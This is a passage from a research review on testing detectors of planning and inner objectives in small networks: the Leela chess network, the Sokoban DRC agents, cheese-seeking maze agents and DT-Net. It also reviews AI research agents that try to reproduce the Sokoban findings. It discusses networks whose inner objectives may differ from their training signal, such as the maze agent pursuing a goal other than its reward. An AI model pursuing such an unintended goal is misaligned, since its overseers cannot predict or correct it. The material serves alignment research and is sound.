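### Three candidates for the objective

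"Win the game" is thus only one candidate for the policy's inner objective. Another is "predict the search", which means giving each move the share of visits the search would give it. A third is "play typical strong moves", which means preferring the kinds of move that usually turn out well, such as those that keep the king safe.

In most positions, all three candidates probably recommend much the same move. They differ in less ordinary ones.

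| Position | Win | Predict the search | Play typical strong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen sacrifice forces checkmate, and a quiet move keeps a small advantage | The sacrifice | The sacrifice, if the search finds the mate | The quiet move |
| The search wrongly rates the only winning move as losing | The winning move | The move that the search visits most | Whichever move looks more normal |
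| Two moves both win for certain, one of them much faster | Either | Usually the faster one | Whichever move looks more normal |

For the second kind of position, researchers need to know the right move without relying on Leela's search. They can use endgames with very few pieces, which chess programs have solved completely. In a master's thesis, Haque (2021) measured the errors of Leela's policy alone and of the full engine in endgames with three to five pieces. In positions where the full engine errs, researchers could check whether the policy makes the same mistake, as a good predictor of the search would.

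### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues mainly studied the first kind of position, where a winning move looks dangerous. They adapted a technique called the *logit lens* to see how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. The technique passes an intermediate layer's activations to the policy output as if they came from the last layer.

Leela's design makes this harder than usual because every layer rescales the activations it receives. A layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Each step has the form

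h_new = Norm(2.34 · h + f(h)),

where f(h) is what the step adds and Norm is the rescaling. To read layer k, the researchers set f to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. The reading therefore shows which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing.

The policy output never received such activations in training, so the readings could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers ran a tournament between the 16 resulting policies, one from the input and one from each of the 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14).

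| Policy read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly over the first few layers, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then rises steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 points. The overall improvement suggests that the readings are meaningful, though a poor reading from an early layer could still mean that the layer's information is in a form the policy output can't use.

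The network doesn't simply become more confident in one move. In one puzzle it solves, a knight sacrifice on g3 forces mate in two. A queen check on g1 loses the queen, and a rook move to h6 doesn't win either.

| Layer | Knight to g3 | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
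| 14 | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |

The right move becomes the network's top choice three times and stops being the top choice twice. The network ends with the right move in this puzzle, but in others it ranks the right move first and then ends with a different one.

### Solutions that appear and disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if an intermediate layer solves it but the full network doesn't. They ran the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if it found all the player's moves or gave checkmate. The full network solved 88.6%. The published results imply that an intermediate layer had solved roughly 450 of the 1,140 puzzles the full network failed, or about two in five. The same pattern appears in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

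Some of these earlier solutions could be luck, since each puzzle gives the network 15 chances to be right before the final answer. The researchers looked more closely at the 8,648 forgotten puzzles on which they had repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. The reading from layer 13 still favours the right move in 43.7% of them, and the reading after the last layer's attention step favours it in 63.4%. The final feed-forward step then removes the right move from first place in all of that 63.4%. Lucky guesses scattered through the network wouldn't concentrate right answers at the end like this, and the usual signs of look-ahead also appear in the 8,648 puzzles.

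In the forgotten puzzles, the network typically plays a quiet move when the right move is a forcing one. The right move is a check in 76.9% of these puzzles and a capture in 78.0%, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Almost half of the puzzles (45.6%) end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the policy's choice. But the policy has to assess a sacrifice before it is played, while the value output receives a new position with the sacrifice already on the board. The network can therefore often identify the better outcome one move later, but this doesn't show that the information was available in the network when it selected its move.

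### Steering the network away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned general preferences for safe moves and that these override the result of its look-ahead. Such preferences would make sense, because most moves that give away a queen are bad.

To measure them, the researchers used scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety. For each concept c and each layer's policy π, they calculated the average change that a move would make:

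Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

For example, a sacrifice might lower king safety by 40 points and a quiet move might raise it by 20. A policy that gives the sacrifice a 70% probability and the quiet move the rest has an average change in king safety of −22, while one that gives the sacrifice 20% has an average of +8. Up to the middle layers, the policies favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

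This shift could accompany the override without causing it, so the researchers intervened. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases the network's preference for a concept, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. They then moved the activations of all 64 squares along that direction or against it.

The best edit made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It worked best at layer 13, just before the last layer, where it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength of the edit on a random half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 splits. When they also chose the concept and layer separately for each split, the best concept was always one of the four related to safety. The edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose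 it (65% in an earlier version of the paper), and edits along random directions did much worse.

A second edit gives more specific support. This edit, made at layer 2, strengthened the network's tendency to expose the opponent's king and raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the readings from the intermediate layers barely changed, and about three quarters of the gain in the log odds of the right move came in the last layer. The edit therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the override rather than by helping the network find the solution in the first place.

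The puzzles favour aggressive play, which weakens both results. The winning move is nearly always a check, capture or sacrifice, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should improve its score, whether or not safe play was the original problem. With the best edit, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to override, but it failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before the edit.

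The researchers tested a related objection, that their safety concepts merely stand in for types of move such as captures. Concepts that better distinguish these types do tend to steer the network more strongly. But three of the four safety concepts, all except own king safety, steer it more strongly than this relationship predicts. So a preference for safe play probably contributes to the override, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements it. It would also help to know how the edited network plays in ordinary games, where caution is more often right.

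### Comparing the moves with the training target

If the search made the same mistakes as the policy on the forgotten puzzles, the policy would be doing what it was trained to do, and the puzzles would be weak evidence about the network's objective. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the search made these mistakes by running it with the settings used to generate the network's training data.

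| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits most often go to the right move | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Average share of visits for the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability from the full network | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Median probability from layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |

The network's choices in forgotten puzzles are therefore mistakes by the standard of its own training signal. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the policy from layer 13 is closer to the target than the final policy is, compared with 7.3% of solved puzzles. That contrast is partly due to the researchers sorting the puzzles by whether the full network was right. The tournament shows that the last layer greatly improves ordinary play. Training can therefore favour a last layer that is right on average, even if it is wrong in rare positions.

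In nearly all forgotten puzzles, the right move is best under both "win" and "predict the search", but the network plays a different move. "Play typical strong moves" fits these puzzles best, but it fits poorly on the many puzzles where the network plays a surprising sacrifice. None of the three candidate objectives can account for all of these results if the network is assumed to pursue it reliably.

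In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the search also misses the winning move, usually because the value output wrongly rates the resulting position as lost. These are real positions where winning and predicting the search require different moves. But they can't show which goal the network follows, because the researchers included only puzzles that the network gets wrong. A fair test would select positions where the search makes a mistake, without first checking the policy's answer.

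The complete engine behaves differently from the network. It plays the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it searches 2,048. An objective inferred from the engine's games may therefore be wrong for the network inside it.

### Finding look-ahead without finding the objective

A detector that examined Leela's internals in a forgotten puzzle could correctly report that the network represents a line leading to checkmate and that this line influences its output. But it would be wrong if it then concluded that the network steers towards checkmate and predicted the mating move, because the look-ahead raises the probability of that move and something else in the network lowers it by more. A detector that examined only the moves could wrongly report that the network never represented the mate.

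To infer an objective, a detector would need to find what settles such conflicts. In Leela, much of this seems to happen in the last feed-forward step, but knowing the location doesn't show whether the preference for safety is part of the network's objective or a rule of thumb that helps it win and sometimes fails. The Sokoban agent's choice of routes raises the same problem.

One could try to separate these with pairs of positions that have the same sacrifice and the same apparent danger, where the sacrifice forces mate in one and wins only a pawn in the other. If the network is cautious because caution helps it win, it should play the sacrifice much more often when it forces mate. The forgotten mates show that a forced mate doesn't always overcome the caution, but a network that aimed to win and calculated unreliably would also miss some of them.

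## Using these networks to test detectors

Taufeeque and colleagues released their Sokoban agents in 2024 as "model organisms" of planning and named the automatic detection of mesa-optimizers as a longer-term aim. A network can serve as a labelled test item only if its label is reliable, and the reliability of the labels varies a lot between the main cases.

| Network | Training signal | Represents future actions? | Compares alternatives? | Inner objective | Differs from training signal? | Weights |
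|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking maze agent (5×5 region) | Reward for reaching the cheese | Not shown | Not shown | Disputed | Yes, judging by behaviour | Used by outside teams |
| DT-Net maze solver | Solved mazes | Marks a route but makes no moves | Apparently not | Hardly any to find | Follows a different rule on loops | Released |
| Sokoban DRC(3,3) | Reward for placing boxes and finishing, penalty per step | Established | Established for some single-box routes, disputed for whole levels | Partly known | Disputed; route choice seems to ignore the step penalty | Released |
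| Leela | Search visits (policy), game results (value) | Established for some forcing lines | Open | Unknown | Unknown | Used by outside teams |

The Sokoban agent has the most complete set of answers to check a detector against. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also published the weights of the DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, along with the trained probes, so other researchers can repeat many of the measurements.

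The table contains no complete positive example for testing a detector meant to find optimizers with unintended goals. Such a network would have a demonstrated search and an inner objective that differs from the training reward, and researchers would know that objective independently of the methods under test. The Sokoban agent comes closest, but the papers disagree about its search, and the evidence that it ignores route length comes from one specially built level. The maze agent's behavior departs from its reward, but nobody has identified its objective or shown that it searches. DT-Net has little that could be called an objective, and Leela's objective is unknown.

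### What each kind of detector can be scored on

Testers can check a detector of plan representations against the Sokoban path channels, since editing those channels changes the agent's moves in the predicted way. The detector should have to identify which moves the network represents and where, because "this network plans" is too easy to guess. A tester can then make the edits that the answer implies and count how often the agent responds as predicted. For Leela, the reliable label is much narrower, namely that information about the third move affects the choice of the first in certain forcing lines.

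The tester also has to choose a definition of planning before seeing the detector's results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* defines an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. Bush and colleagues therefore describe the chess results as evidence of look-ahead, not of a wider capacity to plan. A detector that reported planning in Leela would be correct if planning meant look-ahead, but nobody yet knows whether it would be correct under this stricter definition.

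When testing whether a detector can identify search, the safest labels are claims about particular mechanisms. For example, a detector should be able to find the competition between two routes for the same box in the Sokoban agent, but it shouldn't be scored on whether the agent compares solutions to a whole level. DT-Net could serve as a provisional negative control if the tester's definition of search excludes dead-end filling.

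Agents with built-in planning provide clearer positive examples. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained two such agents on Sokoban. MuZero runs a tree search over a learned model of the game, while Thinker learns which imagined moves to try in such a model. Giving a predictor the sequence of moves that MuZero's search visited most raised its accuracy on the agent's next five actions from 40% to 87%.

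But these agents keep a readable record of the lines they try, so their search is much easier to find than search hidden in activations. A tester could make the task harder by withholding Thinker's record and having the detector infer from the activations which lines the agent had tried. The test would still use an agent whose designers gave it the means to search.

The labels are weakest for recovering the objective. Nobody can mark "it pursues the cheese" right or wrong for the maze agent, but a tester can use that answer to predict the mouse's choices. A recovered objective adds little if its predictions are worse than those of the existing regression on three distances. Even if its predictions are better, it could still be wrong about the network's internals, because many objectives can produce the same behaviour.

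For the Sokoban agent, the most usable label would be its apparent indifference to route length, once tests in more levels had confirmed it.

### Scoring an automatic channel labeller

Taufeeque and colleagues have already run a small test of a detector of plan representations. To find path channels in four more networks without inspecting every channel by eye, they wrote a procedure that labels channels automatically. They compared its labels for the original network with those they had assigned by hand.

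For each channel and direction, the procedure uses the AUC to measure how well a square's activation predicts a later move from that square. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the move happens has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The procedure also tries shifting the channel slightly relative to the board, and it tries both signs because some channels mark moves with negative values. It assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95. It then calls a channel long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and short-term if the reverse holds.

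A labeller can make two kinds of mistake. *Precision* is the share of its labels that match the hand labels, so it falls with every false alarm. *Recall* is the share of the hand labels that it finds, so it falls with every miss. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · hits / (channels found + channels labelled by hand).

The procedure scored 73.7% on box and agent channels. It also found three of the four channels that mark the next action on the agent's square and all four that spread that action over the grid.

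The paper doesn't give the number of hits, but one set of counts fits. The hand-made list contains 38 box and agent channels, including the eight for the next action, and the automatic list for this network also seems to contain 38. If 28 channels appear on both lists, then

F1 = 2 · 28 / (38 + 38) = 73.7%.

On this reconstruction, the procedure assigned ten labels that the researchers hadn't and missed ten that they had.

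Two simple baselines help put the score in context. A labeller that marked all 96 of the network's channels would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 39.6% and an F1 of 56.7%. Marking 38 channels at random would produce about 15 hits and an F1 of roughly 40%. The automatic procedure clearly does better than either, but its F1 is only 17 points higher than that of marking every channel. Both baselines would be lower if a hit also required the right direction.

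The score probably didn't require the right type of movement. The automatic list has 31 box channels and seven agent channels, while the hand-made list has 20 and 18. At most 27 channels could therefore match in both identity and type, for a maximum F1 of 71.1%. Either the score ignored type or the reconstructed counts are slightly off.

Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the hand labels. The researchers' notes describe channels 2 and 23 in the second layer only as marking leftward box moves, but their table of groups lists both among the combined channels. Labelling these two "box left" would lower the procedure's score, even though that label matches the notes.

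The exercise shows that a simple rule can roughly reproduce the judgement of the researchers who found the channels. This agreement somewhat supports the counts for the other four networks, where the procedure found between 28 and 36 channels. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the researchers and the procedure both looked for activations that match later moves. A channel can predict a move very well without affecting it, as the earlier Sokoban probes showed.

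The exercise also had no negative control. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how often a channel passes the 0.95 threshold by chance, which is more likely because the procedure tries many shifts and both signs. If the researchers adjusted the threshold while looking at the hand labels, the F1 score would be too high. A fairer test would fix the procedure first, then have people label one of the other four networks without seeing the procedure's output.

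### AI research agents on the Sokoban task

In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested their Sokoban network as a possible test case for automating interpretability. Du and Chung (2026) ran a similar test in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, using the set-up from Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung co-wrote. They gave AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent, but no web access, and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. They then checked the systems' final reports for 11 findings from the original paper.

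| System | Probing (4 findings) | Plan formation (4) | Interventions (3) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 52.8% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 18.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

Station is Du and Chung's own system. It runs six AI agents that choose their own research directions and read one another's results. A supervising agent discourages them from changing direction too soon, and every so often each agent has to review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. Without the supervisor and the reviews, Station's score fell to 57.9%.

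The systems found it much easier to read future moves from the network than to explain how the plan forms or to change it. The other systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which limited the rest of their work. Even Station did not discover that the network builds routes both forwards from boxes and backwards from target squares.

The grading looks reliable. A language model graded the reports, and one of the original paper's authors graded six of them without knowing which system had produced each one. The two agreed on 64 of 66 judgements.

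The exercise has gaps as a test of detectors, though. The only network it used does represent plans, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The second half of the question also presupposes that there are plans to find, and none of the 11 findings concerns the agent's objective.

At least three of the findings describe how Bush and colleagues worked as well as what the network does. They require a probe that reads a small area of the board, an edit along a direction learned by the probe, and test levels with a short and a long route. A system that discovered the path channels directly could lose marks on these findings, even though the path channels give a more detailed explanation.

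Some of the AI models may have seen the original paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and their training data runs as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the other systems recovered little, as did simply prompting a model, and that findings counted towards the score only if experimental evidence supported them. Pure recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a vague memory of which properties to probe for could still have helped, because much depended on that choice.

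Nobody seems to have run a detector of inner objectives on any of the networks in the first table. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, but it didn't cover blogs, forums or news, so an informal attempt may exist.

### Circular labels

Most of the labels come from probes, patching and ablation, and researchers build detectors from the same tools. If a detector based on probes agrees with a label based on probes, both may be wrong for the same reason. The 2024 Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that predict a move without causing it. A second probe trained on the same data would probably have given weight to them too, and the agreement would have looked like confirmation.

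The best reply is that the labels don't all depend on one tool. The account of the path channels also draws on the network's weights, and it led to a successful prediction about how to improve the agent on larger boards. DT-Net's label comes from comparing its answers with those of a known algorithm. A tester can therefore choose labels whose evidence differs as much as possible from the detector's method. For example, a tester could score a probe against the effects of editing the weights.

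This reply works fairly well for plan representations but is much weaker for objectives, where researchers have few kinds of evidence and most of it is behavioural.

### Networks chosen because they looked like planners

Taufeeque and colleagues say in their slides that they picked this network because Sokoban is a standard benchmark for planning algorithms, the trained network already behaved as if it planned, and its small size makes it easier to study. Jenner and colleagues likewise chose chess puzzles in which look-ahead should matter. A detector could do well on such obvious cases and still miss a network that plans only occasionally.

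Selection also makes positive results look more trustworthy than they would be elsewhere. Suppose a detector flags 90% of planners and 10% of other networks. In a collection of 100 networks where half are planners, it flags 45 planners and five others, so 90% of the flagged networks are planners. In a collection of 1,000 networks with only 20 planners, it flags 18 planners and 98 others, so about 16% of the flagged networks are planners.

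Even an unrepresentative test collection can expose failures. If a detector can't find plans in a network where researchers know which channels hold them, there is little reason to trust it on harder cases. The selected networks are therefore better for rejecting detectors than for estimating how often a detector will be right in practice.

### Right three times out of three

If a detector gave the right answer for three independent networks, its true hit rate could still be low. A detector with hit rate p gets n out of n right with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

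p = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3, the bound is only 37%. It rises to 55% for five correct answers out of five, and a tester would need 29 out of 29 to raise it above 90%. By the same arithmetic, a detector with no false alarms in three negative controls could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

The five DRC(3,3) networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained don't solve this problem, because they share an architecture, a training set and a reward. A detector that works on one will probably work on the others for the same reasons. Repeated runs on one network, like those of the AI research systems, measure how consistent a detector is but don't measure how well it would do on a different network.

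Even a single network can provide thousands of small test items. For example, a tester could have the detector predict the effect of an edit in each of 10,000 Sokoban positions and get a very precise score. That precision would apply only to the network tested, so it would be reasonable to report the score separately from the number of networks and not count each position as an independent case.

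### Too few networks known not to plan

A network with random weights is an easy negative control, but a detector can pass this test just by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. A competent network that doesn't plan is a more useful control, though such networks are surprisingly hard to identify.

An experiment by Chung and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They classified their DRC agent as planning implicitly and a plain convolutional agent as non-planning, mainly by how such agents behave. They then trained models to predict each agent's next five actions, with and without access to its hidden activations. The activations improved the predictions moderately for both agents.

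If the convolutional agent doesn't plan, treating the improvement as a sign of planning produces a false positive. The researchers suggest that hidden activations may just be easier to learn from than the raw board. But later probes decoded plans from Sokoban ResNets, which also lack memory, so the convolutional agent, meant as a negative control, may plan too. Unless we know whether it does, the experiment can't distinguish a good detector from a poor one.

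A negative control can be a task on which a network doesn't plan, rather than a whole network that never plans. Whether a network plans may depend on the task, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests. It tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, encodes a later token in advance and whether this encoding influences the tokens leading up to it. Gemma-2-2B planned on some coding tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which. It also improvised on a poetry task where earlier work had found planning in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

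Testers could use the game networks in the same way. In Leela, they could compare puzzles where the third move strongly affects the first with puzzles where it doesn't. In the Sokoban agent, they could use the 37 channels outside the path groups as negatives for a detector designed to locate plans. These controls would penalise a detector that finds plans everywhere, but they are imperfect, since some of those channels have unclear roles and a weak effect in Leela doesn't rule out look-ahead.

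### From game networks to language models

The Sokoban agent is small and stores its plan on a grid that matches the board. The automatic labeller depends on this grid, because it compares each activation with what later happens on the corresponding square. Language models have no such grid, and it isn't obvious in advance what would count as a "future move" in text.

The chess network Leela is somewhat closer to a language model, since it is a transformer nearly as large as the early language model GPT-2 small. But it has one token for each square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a move.

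The argument for using small networks anyway is that finding a method's failures on them takes little effort. If a method depends on a grid, it will visibly fail once the grid is removed, and if it fails even with the grid, it isn't worth scaling up. This argument supports using small networks as an early test, but it gives no reason to expect that a method that passes will work on a large language model.

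Language-model agents in simple worlds may be a useful step between these networks and language models in ordinary use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts such agents in grid worlds and tries to decode their maps and plans from the activations. The decoded plan had the right length in only 16% of cases before the model reasoned in text and 19% afterwards, though the median error was just one step. The paper also includes patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B in which either the agent's or the goal's position changes. In a grid world, the tester knows the real map and the goal given to the model, which is more than anyone knows about a language model in ordinary use. However, the given goal isn't necessarily the model's inner objective.

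### Possible repairs

The additions below could make these networks more useful for testing detectors. They are inferences from the published results, and none seems to have been tried in published work.

Checkpoints from early in training can serve as negative controls, because they have the same architecture as the finished network and are run on the same levels. In the Sokoban agent, the competition between routes took shape only by about 19 million steps, so checkpoints from before 10 million steps should lack that mechanism. A detector that reports the mechanism in those checkpoints is wrong. Bush and colleagues also saved early checkpoints of their own agent, which a tester could use to check whether a detector's output changes when the agent's plans become readable.

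Early copies also play badly, so a detector could get the right answers just by tracking skill. A tester could prevent this by pairing networks that solve similar shares of levels. For example, the ResNet after a billion steps plays about as well as the DRC(3,3) after 100 million, but only the DRC can carry a plan from one move to the next. An early copy that lacks one mechanism may still have a plan, so its label should specify the mechanism. It is unclear whether the public release includes copies this early. If it doesn't, someone would have to repeat the start of training.

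Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with cheese placed in regions of different sizes. Nobody knows any of these agents' exact objectives, but larger regions generally made the cheese matter more in distant parts of the maze. Researchers could therefore test a detector of objectives by using it to rank the agents by how much the cheese matters to them, without information about how each was trained. A random ranking of five agents would be right only one time in 120, so even a short series would be a fairly demanding test.

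A detector could put the networks in the correct order without finding an objective. It might instead have found how strongly each network responds to distant cheese, which could be a matter of perception. The trend in behaviour may also be uneven, so the tester should measure it first and leave out agents whose behaviour doesn't fit the order.

New agents could provide finer steps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a method that alters levels by placing the cheese at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise. Training agents with different values of α would change how often the cheese is outside the corner without changing the mazes themselves.

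Researchers could test a detector by having it rank the four Sokoban agents by their penalties for waiting. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. A failure would be hard to interpret, because an agent can learn when to wait without representing the penalty. The test is therefore better suited to detectors meant to infer the training reward than to those meant to read an objective from the activations.

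**Matched pairs with different goals.** *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains convolutional agents in 8×8 mazes, where reaching a goal object gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives −0.1. The goal has one of four shapes and one of three colours, and some mazes also contain a distractor that doesn't affect the reward. One could train two agents on identical mazes containing a red cross and a blue ring, rewarding one agent for reaching the cross and the other for reaching the ring, then test whether a detector can identify from their weights which agent was rewarded for which object.

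Unlike the existing networks, these agents would differ in a known way in what they learned to reach. The tester still wouldn't know whether the first agent pursues crosses, red things or only red crosses. Mazes with a red ring and a blue cross could separate the first two possibilities, and a detector that predicted the outcome before anyone ran the agent would have passed a real test of objective recovery. This wouldn't test whether the detector can identify search, because agents in such small mazes may not compare routes.

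**Held-out training runs.** Researchers could develop a detector on the original Sokoban agent and keep the other four networks for the final test. This would catch detectors that depend on accidents of one training run, such as which channel marks leftward pushes. The existing labels for these four networks come only from the automatic procedure, so someone who hasn't seen the detector's answers should label a sample of channels by hand and confirm the labels with edits. The tester should also fix the scoring rules in advance, as Du and Chung did for their 11 findings. To learn whether a detector depends on the DRC architecture, the tester would need edited and labelled plans in a different kind of network, and the Sokoban ResNet is the obvious one to try first.
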